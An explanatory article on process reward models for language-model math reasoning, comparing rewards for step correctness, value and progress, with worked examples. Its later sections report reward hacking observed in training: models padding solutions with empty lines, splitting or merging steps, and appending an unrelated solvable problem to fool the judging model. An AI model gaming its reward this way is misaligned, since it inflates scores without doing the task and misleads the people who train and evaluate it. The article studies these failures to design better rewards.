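# Rewarding progress instead of correctness at each step of a language model's reasoning

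## Step rewards and the problem of partial work

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a language model's reasoning, while an outcome reward model (ORM) scores only the finished solution. Developers use step scores in reinforcement learning to decide which steps a model should produce more often, and in search to decide which partial solutions to spend more computing time on. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring a step by its progress, meaning how much it changes the chance that the solution ends in a correct answer, rather than by its validity, as was customary. To measure that chance, they had a second model, the prover, finish the solution from before and from after the step. They then trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict the difference between the two chances.

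### A solution as a series of choices

When a language model solves a math problem, Setlur and colleagues treat each line of its output as a step and the whole solution as a Markov decision process, the standard formalism in reinforcement learning for choices that build on earlier choices. The state is the question plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next step. The base policy, which developers are training or searching over, is written π, and the prover is written μ.

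The only randomness in this process is in the model's choice of step. Adding a line to a text always produces the same text plus that line, whereas a robot arm that pushes a cup may send it somewhere unexpected. If the state before step $h$ is $s_h = (x, a_1, \ldots, a_{h-1})$, where $x$ is the question and each $a$ is a step, then choosing $a_h$ always leads to $s_{h+1} = (x, a_1, \ldots, a_h)$. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same process at the level of tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time. They point out that the number of possible states multiplies with every token, so a reward model has to score states unlike any in its training data, increasingly so as training moves the policy further from its starting point.

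The outcome reward comes only at the end, and is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Every earlier step gets a reward of 0, however useful it was. A program can compute the outcome reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. When there is no reference answer, an outcome reward model (ORM) predicts the reward.

### Value and progress

The direct way to judge how promising an unfinished solution looks is to have a policy finish it many times and count the correct answers. Each sampled completion is called a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed estimates the value of the state, which here is the unfinished solution.

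- $V^\pi(s)$ is the chance that π reaches a correct answer from state $s$.
- $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same chance if the next step is $a$ and π chooses everything after it.
- $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage, the technical name for progress.

Because a step leads to exactly one new state, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value after the step, and the advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it.

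Suppose a model has written the first line of a solution, and 40 of 100 rollouts from there reach the right answer, giving a value of 0.4. The model now has three possible next lines.

| Next line | Probability under π | Value after it (Q) | Progress (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful substitution | 0.25 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| A restatement of the question | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A sign error | 0.25 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

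The value before the line is the average of the values after it, weighted by the probabilities (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4), so a policy's progress, measured by its own values, always averages zero. The restatement makes no progress, but it contains nothing false, so a score for validity would rate it the same as the substitution. All of these numbers also depend on which policy finishes the solution. A stronger model might recover from the sign error nine times in ten, in which case the error would barely lower the value estimated from that model's rollouts.

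### From a score to a change in the model

Policy-gradient methods turn scores into changes in the model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to a single shape:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_h \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the gradient term is the direction to move them to make step $a_h$ more likely in state $s_h$. The size of $\Psi_h$ sets how far they move. If $\Psi_h$ is positive, they move in that direction, and if it is negative, they move in the opposite direction, which makes the step less likely.

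The design choices are in how to define $\Psi_h$. Using the total reward of the solution works, but makes the updates noisy. Two adjustments reduce the noise without changing the average update. The first drops every reward that came before the step, since the step cannot have caused it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimization, calls what remains the reward-to-go. The second subtracts a baseline, which can be any number that depends only on the state. With the value as the baseline, $\Psi_h$ measures how much more reward the solution earned from that point than the policy earns on average.

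Estimating the value once required a second network about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which avoids this by sampling a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work) and using their average reward as the baseline. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. In general, with $k$ of $R$ answers correct, each correct answer gets $1 - k/R$ and each wrong one gets $-k/R$, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. (*DeepSeekMath* also divides by the group's standard deviation, which several later versions don't do.) The method is coarse because it gives every step of an answer the same number, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. A useful substitution in a solution that fails later is therefore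 penalized as much as the mistakes.

Step rewards can repair this, but a designer has to decide which rewards to train each step on. Return-to-go credit uses the sum of all rewards from that step onward, while own-step credit uses only the step's own process reward. Suppose the model makes the substitution (the value rises from 0.4 to 0.8), then makes a mistake (back to 0.4), then makes another and gives a wrong answer (0). The three progress rewards are +0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, which are also the own-step credits. The return-to-go credits are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.4, so the substitution counts as a bad step even though it doubled the chance of success.

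That is a single sample. If the values come from π itself, later slips and recoveries balance out over many samples, and the substitution averages +0.4 under both kinds of credit. If the values come from a different prover, the two kinds of credit generally train π differently even on average. Return-to-go credit is better justified in theory because it follows the gradient of the total reward. Own-step credit doesn't follow that gradient, since a step that makes later rewards possible gets no share of them, but it does prevent a step from gaining credit from a string of rewarded steps after it.

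Some methods credit a step with the rewards of later steps, while others combine the outcome reward with the step's own process reward. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* sums the normalised rewards of the steps that follow, which is return-to-go credit. Setlur and colleagues weight each step by $Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)$. The first term carries the outcome reward to every step, and the second, scaled by α, measures the progress of that step alone. Several other designs follow the same pattern. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) adds to GRPO's outcome term 1.2 times the step's own gain in the model's belief in the correct answer. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) and *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which covers models that operate graphical interfaces, also keep the outcome term and add each action's own process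 reward.

### When every answer is wrong

GRPO scores each answer against the average for its group. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, they all score the same as the average, and the policy learns nothing from the question, as *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) notes. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, all $K$ answers in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this probability as about 18.5% at $p = 0.1$ and 2.8% at $p = 0.2$. The same formula gives 85% at $p = 0.01$. The model therefore most often learns nothing from the hardest questions, which are presumably the ones a developer most wants it to learn from.

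*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such questions the "dead zone" and reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems in the paper's hard set, even with 16 tries at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of questions for which the model produced no correct answer and the model's performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse checkpoint will fail more questions whatever made it worse.

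Long tasks make the problem worse. If a task has $n$ parts and the model gets each right with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^n$. When $p = 1/2$ and $n = 20$, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, prove that under outcome rewards the update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. In one of their simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

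There is a theoretical case that missing step rewards are not to blame. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, and they put any gap seen in practice down to the algorithms. But the theorem depends on coverage: the training data must contain, often enough, the states and steps that a good policy would visit. For a model that almost never completes a solution, this is exactly what the data lack. (The usual escape, that many different paths lead through the same state, is not available when the state is the entire text so far. Covering the last step of a correct solution then means covering the whole solution.)

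### Payment for part of the work

The obvious remedy is to reward individual steps. A model that gets five of eight steps right then receives some reward, which distinguishes its attempt from one that went wrong at the start. But rewarding part of the work can also encourage the model to do only that part.

Suppose a scheme gives a reward of 0.2 for a valid step, −0.5 for an invalid one and 1 for a correct answer, on a problem with three easy steps and a hard one that completes it. The easy steps earn 0.6. If the model gets the hard step right one time in ten, attempting it adds an expected 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.33, while stopping adds 0, so the model does better to stop. Attempting the step beats stopping only if the model succeeds more than about 29% of the time, and a model that has stopped trying is unlikely to reach that rate. A policy that always gets the hard step right would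 earn 1.8, so finishing is still the best policy under this scheme, but training doesn't move the model towards it.

Other schemes change which policy is best. Fu and colleagues consider rewarding a model for each intermediate result that it shares with a reference solution. An attempt that reaches many of these results and then fails can receive more reward than one that reaches the right answer by another route. They fix this by counting all the intermediate results as reached once the model reaches the right answer, so any correct solution receives the full reward. They prove that the best policies are then the same as under the outcome reward, assuming that some policy reaches the answer with probability 1. A failed attempt still keeps its partial reward, whereas under potential-based shaping the added rewards cancel over a whole solution.

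The assumption matters if, for example, the only route to the answer works half the time and otherwise yields none of the reference results. Taking that route earns half the full amount on average, which is less than a policy earns by reliably stopping at three quarters of the reference results.

Training may also fail to find the best policy even when the reward leaves that policy unchanged. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified setting in which the push on each output is its probability times its advantage. In their simulations, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. If the policy starts out producing the mediocre output 20% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the average reward is −0.62. Subtracting that average from each reward gives an advantage of 1.42 for the mediocre output and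 1.62 for the best one. The pushes are then 0.284 and 0.016 respectively, so training pushes the mediocre output more than 17 times as hard. Once the policy produces mostly the mediocre output, the gradient nearly vanishes. Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network, so on its own it would be weak evidence for a claim about language models. Shang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts that each carried two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was noticeably easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could leave the model with only the easy one, while an all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. With some other unequal pairs, though,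 the model learned both constraints quickly under the partial reward, even when it failed to learn both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. An all-or-nothing reward also needs an occasional full success to start from, which a model in the dead zone does not have.

Any step reward, including one for progress, therefore raises two questions. Is the policy that is best for final answers still best once step rewards are added? And can a model in training still gain by stopping at safe partial work?

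## Choosing what a step reward measures

Whether a model can gain by stopping at safe partial work depends first on what the step reward measures. Developers have trained process reward models (PRMs) to predict whether a step is correct, the value of the solution after it, or the progress it makes. Each choice has a good argument behind it, and the three can give conflicting scores for the same step.

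### Correctness

Early PRMs were trained on human labels of reasoning steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they repeatedly sampled solutions from a 70-billion-parameter language model and trained it on those with correct final answers. For process supervision, they trained the same model to imitate solutions written by people. They also trained a PRM on labels from annotators, who compared 1,560 model solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before that mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect.

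Outcome supervision and imitation of people gave almost the same rate of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. They differed more in what Uesato and colleagues call trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that still contain a wrong step. This was 19.8% with outcome supervision and 11.4% with imitation. These numbers are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

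So on easy problems, human step labels improved the reasoning but hardly increased the number of correct answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested step labels again with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any training on human feedback), far more labels and the harder MATH dataset. Their labelers marked every step as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to pick the best of up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, not to train the model that wrote them. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of both an ORM and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent American high-school exams and math contests, with 100 samples each, the PRM's picks were right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8% and the majority's 61.3%.

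The comparison with the ORM was confounded because the two reward models had been trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them. The models trained on process labels still performed better at every amount of data tested.

The best argument for rewarding correctness is that a step label identifies the line where a twenty-line solution goes wrong, while an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Correctness labels also reward reasoning that people endorse, which Lightman and colleagues count as an advantage for AI alignment. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse a student more than it helps. They add that understandable reasoning may in the longer term help people notice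 when a system gets good-looking results by deception.

Human step labels, however, measure more than validity. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to count a step as a major mistake if it expressed something incorrect or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. Lightman and colleagues let labelers mark a step "neutral" if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, which postponed the decision about whether such steps are good or bad. In both designs, labelers were partly judging where the step leads, which a developer can measure without them.

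### Value

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as its potential to reach the correct answer. They sample several rollouts from the unfinished solution using a model they call the completer, which acts as the prover. If two of eight rollouts reach the reference answer, the step gets a soft label of 0.25, which is an estimate of its value. Its hard label is 1, because a single success is enough. The only human contribution to these labels is the reference answer.

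This made it practical for Wang and colleagues to annotate about 440,000 solutions. They then used the resulting PRM to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward after every step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, while training with an ORM raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Their PRM also picked MATH solutions better than one trained on PRM800K, but their dataset was four times as large, and the human labels in PRM800K were for solutions by a quite different model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rollout labels are better than human ones, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

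Sampling rollouts from every step still takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and samples eight rollouts from the cut. If any rollout succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half for the error. Otherwise, it searches the first half. For a solution of 16 pieces, this takes about four rounds and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 if it sampled eight from every piece.

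OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches the failed ones for further errors. It prefers failures that branch off from a state with a high value, since they contain mistakes that the model usually avoids. For the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels, against 200,000 from the exhaustive method. They trained a PRM on 1.5 million of these and used its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions. Google's Gemini Pro then solved 69.4% of the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 67.6% when the PRM had learned from PRM800K. (Luo and colleagues advertise an improvement from 51%, but a plain majority vote already reaches 67.2%.)

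Value is an attractive reward because it measures what the developer wants to increase, the chance of a correct answer. A true statement that doesn't help solve the problem leaves that chance unchanged, so it scores lower than a step that raises it. Developers can also produce as many labels as their computing power and reference answers allow, without needing people to check the mathematics in each step.

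### Progress

A value label can also mostly reflect earlier steps. If the value is already 0.9, a pointless next step still scores 0.9, while an excellent step from a value of 0.1 may score only 0.4. Progress subtracts the value before the step, which removes the contribution of earlier steps.

Setlur and colleagues have a separate argument against rewarding correctness. They argue that a step reward should help the model find correct final answers, which may require steps that are trivial, repetitive or even wrong. For example, someone looking for an unknown whole number might write "the number is 12", find that 12 is too small, and look higher. The guess is false but narrows the search. A PRM for correctness gives it a low score, whereas a progress reward can be positive if solutions succeed more often after the failed guess than before it.

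The verifier they propose, the process advantage verifier (PAV), is a model trained to predict

$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - V^\mu(s_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

where μ is the prover. The value before this step is the value after the previous one, which gives the second equality. Once trained, a PAV scores a step from the text alone, without a reference answer or new rollouts.

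### One solution, three sets of rewards

Suppose a prover solves a problem 20% of the time from the question alone. The model being trained restates the question, takes a useful step, adds a true but irrelevant remark, and then makes a mistake.

| Step | Prover's success after it | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Useful step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
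| True but irrelevant remark | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slip | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 3 | 1.3 | −0.1 |

A reward for correctness gives the useful step no more than the restatement. A reward for value gives the useful step more than the restatement, but it gives the irrelevant remark as much as the useful step and still gives the slip a positive reward. Progress is the only one of the three measures that rewards the useful step more than every other line, and the only one that gives the slip a negative reward.

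The totals differ even more if the model pads its solution with null steps, which leave the chance of success unchanged, like the restatement and the irrelevant remark. If it inserts ten more of them while the prover's chance of success is 0.5, they add 10 to the total for correctness, 5 to the total for value and nothing to the total for progress. Each progress reward is the difference between neighbouring values, so the rewards always sum to the last value minus the first (here 0.1 − 0.2), however many steps lie between them.

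These totals matter only when a method adds up the rewards, as many reinforcement learning methods do. When a PRM only ranks finished solutions, developers usually combine its scores differently. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, so a null step can't raise the score and may lower it slightly. Wang and colleagues take the lowest score of any step, which padding can't raise either. Luo and colleagues multiply the scores from a PRM trained on soft value labels. If its predictions are accurate, ten null steps at 0.5 would divide the product by about a thousand, even though the steps are harmless. A PRM can therefore judge finished solutions well and still be exploitable as a reward in training, where policies have learned to do little except restate the question.

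The difference between value and progress also depends on how training assigns credit. Under own-step credit, subtracting the value before the step acts as an ordinary baseline, so rewarding value and rewarding progress train the policy in the same direction on average. Setlur and colleagues similarly observe that value could replace progress in their theorem, where the update covers every possible next step at once, without changing the result. Under return-to-go credit, rewarding value encourages the policy to add the ten null steps, because each step's credit also includes the rewards of later steps.

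Rewarding correctness favors restatements over attempts at hard steps, even if a developer subtracts the average correctness from each reward. A restatement is almost always valid, while a hard step may fail half the time. After the subtraction, the reward for the restatement is therefore at or above zero, and the reward for attempting the hard step tends to be negative.

### Which partial solutions to keep

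In search, value and progress can lead to different choices even though search doesn't add up the rewards. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam. It samples several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps only the best. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a beam of two partial solutions. The first has a value of 0.60 and the second 0.30, and the policy proposes three next steps for each. The last column adds value and progress with equal weight.

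| Draft | Next step | Value after it | Progress | Value + progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value 0.60) | 1a | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1b | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1c | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 (value 0.30) | 2a | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2b | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2c | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.20 |

A search that ranks steps by value keeps 1c and 1a, so both places in the beam go to continuations of draft 1. It keeps 1a even though that step made the solution worse, and drops 2a, the step that helped most, because 2a started from a weaker position. If the search instead scores each step by its value plus α times its progress, 2a ranks above 1a once α exceeds 0.2, and the beam keeps one continuation of each draft.

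If the values are exact and there is no further search, ranking by value is the better rule. The policy succeeds 55% of the time after 1a and only 50% after 2a. If it finished each retained draft once, at least one would be correct with probability 1 − 0.30 × 0.45 = 86.5% under the value ranking and 1 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 85% under the ranking that includes progress.

The argument for rewarding progress has to come from the search that follows. A draft's value is its chance of success if the policy carries on as usual, but beam search samples several continuations at every later step and keeps the best, so value can understate the prospects of a draft with a few excellent continuations. The scores may also be wrong. If a verifier overrates the opening lines of draft 1, it overrates both 1a and 1c, and a beam that holds only those two has no alternative left. Setlur and colleagues base their case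 on exploration, and they accept that ranking by value won't hurt on every problem, or at all if the beam has unlimited room. Their experiments support them, since adding progress made a search more likely to find at least one correct solution.

### When an invalid step makes progress

A drawback of measuring progress is that an invalid step earns a reward if it leads to the right answer. Suppose the problem is to simplify 16/64, and the model strikes out the two sixes and writes 1/4. The method is invalid, but the answer is correct. If the prover succeeded 60% of the time before this line and always succeeds after it, the line earns +0.4. The outcome reward doesn't correct this, since it also gives full credit for 1/4.

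A wrong step may also go unpenalized. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, a model must solve 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49, and falsely claims that together they imply 10x + 9y = 25. A strong prover notices that the claim looks wrong and still arrives at x = 1 and y = 7, so the false line has a progress of 0 under that prover. Conversely, a valid substitution earns a negative reward if it leads to algebra that the prover usually gets wrong, because the prover's success rate falls. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between labels for value and labels for correctness, and notes that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make the right answer more likely.

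Wang and colleagues measured how often rollout success matches validity by labelling 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand and comparing these labels with hard rollout labels. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the two agreed on 86% of the steps. Methods that compare a step with the steps of reference solutions matched the hand labels on about 75% at best. The 86% agreement is respectable, but the problems were easy and the sample was small. It would also be less impressive if most of the 160 steps were valid, because a rule that approves every step would then do well too.

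With more rollouts the agreement got worse, which Wang and colleagues attributed to false positives. After the slip in the solution above, the prover still succeeds 10% of the time. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, and the chance of that is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. More rollouts therefore make the hard label a worse test of validity, even though they give a better estimate of the value. Soft labels have less of this problem, and in Wang and colleagues' data they moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew. Luo and colleagues report that, on a small set of MATH steps, a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

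Luo and colleagues' binary search has the same weakness, because it assumes that everything before the cut is correct if any completion succeeds. If the completer can recover from an error, the search misses that error and marks a later line as wrong instead.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap can be small. The ORM that Uesato and colleagues trained predicts after every step whether the solution will end in a correct answer, so it is effectively a value model. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcome labels it had learned from. When they used it to choose among samples from the model that imitated people, 4.4% of the correctly answered solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% when they used the PRM. Bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the right whole number in a grade-school problem, and recognising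 a bad step may be easier for an ORM than predicting the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to the dataset.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer difference on MATH. They trained some of their small reward models to predict whether the final answer was correct, and others to predict whether the large PRM approved of the whole solution. The second group chose noticeably better solutions. They attribute this to solutions that reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning, because an answer check approves these and the large PRM often doesn't. Progress under a prover has the same flaw whenever a check of the final answer decides which rollouts succeed.

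The flaw may not matter much if the user only wants the number, but it is disqualifying in a written proof. The model is given the statement to be proved, so only the validity of the steps separates a proof from a failed attempt that ends with the same statement. There is also no reference answer to compare rollouts with, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs one. These problems come from checking only the last line, and a progress reward could still work if a reliable grader checked every line of the finished proof. The value of a partial proof would then be the chance that it ends as a valid one. An invalid step lowers that chance to zero unless a later line withdraws it, so it can't earn a lasting reward. In a formal proof language, a program can do this grading.

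The problem is harder to avoid when no such grader exists and people have to follow the reasoning, as in teaching or monitoring a system for deception. Checking the answer then can't catch the error of a false line that happens to lead to a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues report trace error separately for this reason.

Some developers combine the two measures. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that labels steps by the consensus of rollouts and a language model judge. They also describe two PRMs, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that separately predict a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer. A developer with both scores could reward progress only for steps that are also judged valid. This would withhold reward from the cancelled sixes, but also from the wrong guess that narrows the search, and rewarding such guesses was one reason to reward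 progress.

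## How training exploits rewards for correct steps

Using a PRM only to rank finished solutions does not change the policy, but training with the PRM's scores as rewards shifts the policy towards whatever the PRM scores well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the policy gets no better at the task.

### A reward for every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested the simplest design, which adds the PRM's score for every step to the outcome reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate values. Their PRM was trained on hard rollout labels, with eight rollouts per step. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned its PRM score, at most 1.

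Training on the outcome alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions and fell further in later passes. The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing to the solution. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula". The first five of these lines together earned 4.78, nearly as much as a correct answer. It then added lines like "Step ready" and "Step nothing" until the solution had a return of 146.42.

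The PRM gave those last lines low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20. But when the reward is a sum of scores that can't go below zero, even low-scoring lines increase it, and a thousand lines at 0.13 add 130. A PRM that assessed correctness more accurately wouldn't necessarily help, since "Step ready" contains nothing false.

Gao and colleagues also tested some common remedies by padding a correct solution with empty or repeated lines and comparing its return with the original's. With a length penalty, padded solutions still had higher returns. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps worked better, but still favored a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times. Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five.

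Rewarding value instead of correctness has a similar weakness. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's value after each step rather than its progress, the trained model opened every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Return-to-go credit would explain this, since it encourages null steps when the reward is value. Under own-step credit, where value and progress are equivalent on average, the explanation would have to be noise. (With few samples, a line that always earns a positive reward becomes more likely whenever the model happens to write it, and the alternatives may not come up often enough to balance this.)

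### Splitting, merging and appending

Averaging the step scores prevents the total from growing without limit, but it gives the policy other ways to raise its reward. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) documented several in *ScalePRM*. Their PRM writes out a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. They labelled its training data without reference answers by having a larger model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on each step. They then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under four reward rules.

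One rule gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong step, that share is 75%. Splitting each correct step into three raises it to 90%, although the mistake is still there. The model learned to split steps this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines. Of the four rules, this one produced the least accurate model.

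A second rule gave each step +1/K if it was correct and −1/K if it was wrong, where K is the number of steps. The model then put its whole solution into a single step. This scored higher because the rule subtracts the average step reward once for every step. If the average is 0.05, ten correct steps earn 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while a single correct step earns 0.95. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the division by K, since a single correct step earns the full 1, but ten correct steps also add up to 1 before the subtraction. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, had the same problem with a different step reward. Their model stopped using the double line breaks that separated its steps, and they solved this by subtracting a baseline per token instead of per step.

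The policy could also fool the PRM when the reward depended only on the verdict. After failing to solve the problem, it appended an unrelated one that it could solve, and the PRM judged that one instead. The training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. The model trained on the verdict alone then averaged 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for a reward based on reference answers. This lead is small. Two of the benchmarks are editions of AIME, an American math contest, with 30 questions each, so a single question on either one moves the average by more than a point.

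Selective Advantage produced the most accurate model (44.0%). It gives each step the solution's advantage under the verdict, or zero if that advantage conflicts with the judgement of the step. Correct steps in a failed solution therefore get zero instead of a penalty, and wrong steps in a successful one get zero instead of a reward. But the PRM missed more of the errors in long solutions, so this rule also led to splitting unless the number of steps was penalized.

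### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes that keep the PRM but change how its scores are converted into rewards. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 receives 0 and an empty line that scores 0.13 receives −0.77. This removes the incentive to pad, but it also means that no step can add to the PRM reward and every additional line risks a penalty. With Clip, the small model reached 30.3%, slightly less than with the outcome reward alone.

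The second repair, Delta, looks more like a progress reward because it uses the difference between neighbouring scores. If $p_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, the process reward is

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Delta subtracts in the opposite direction from progress. It takes the current score minus the next one, so a step earns more if the following step is worse. For example, suppose the PRM's scores match the prover's values on the earlier four-line solution that ends in a slip.

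| Step | Score | Delta reward | Sum of Delta rewards from here on | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Useful step | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Irrelevant remark | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slip | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | | 0.2 | | −0.1 |

The Delta rewards always add up to the first step's score, since the other scores cancel. This limits the total, and filler in the middle of a solution adds nothing to it. But PPO uses return-to-go credit, so the model trains on the fourth column, which is identical to the PRM's scores except for the last entry. Delta is therefore a way to get own-step credit for the PRM's score from an algorithm that uses return-to-go credit, not a progress reward. The last step is trained on the outcome alone.

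PPO ignores rewards from before a step because the step normally can't affect them. Under Delta it can, since the reward for step $k-1$ includes $-p_k$. If PPO counted that reward too, the process credit for step $k$ would be $p_{k-1}$, which step $k$ can't influence, and the PRM would provide no training signal after the first step. So Delta trains later steps only because PPO leaves out their effect on the previous step's reward, and the updates don't follow the gradient of the limited total.

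Each step before the last is thus trained on its own score plus 5 times the outcome. Scoring 0.5 higher than an alternative step adds as much reward as leading to a correct answer ten percentage points more often. This design doesn't ensure that the policy with the best final answers earns the most reward. An irrelevant remark also keeps its full score of 0.5, as it would if the reward were value.

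The repairs stopped the collapse and added a little accuracy. Delta alone reached 30.7%, and Clip followed by Delta reached 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward. The larger gain amounts to 43 of the 5,000 test questions in MATH. Gao and colleagues also tried the combination on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Five of the six improved over outcome-only training when each model gave its most probable answer, all by less than a percentage point. All six improved when the answers were sampled at random, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

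### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Wang and colleagues rank finished solutions by their lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training, in a method called PURE. To show what happens when step scores are summed instead, they give a solution with three lines of planning followed by six lines of calculation, some of them wrong. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. Summing gave the planning lines credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, but the first line of calculation received −0.17 because it came just before the mistakes, even though the PRM had scored it 0.90. With summed rewards, the model learned to plan its solutions without carrying them out.

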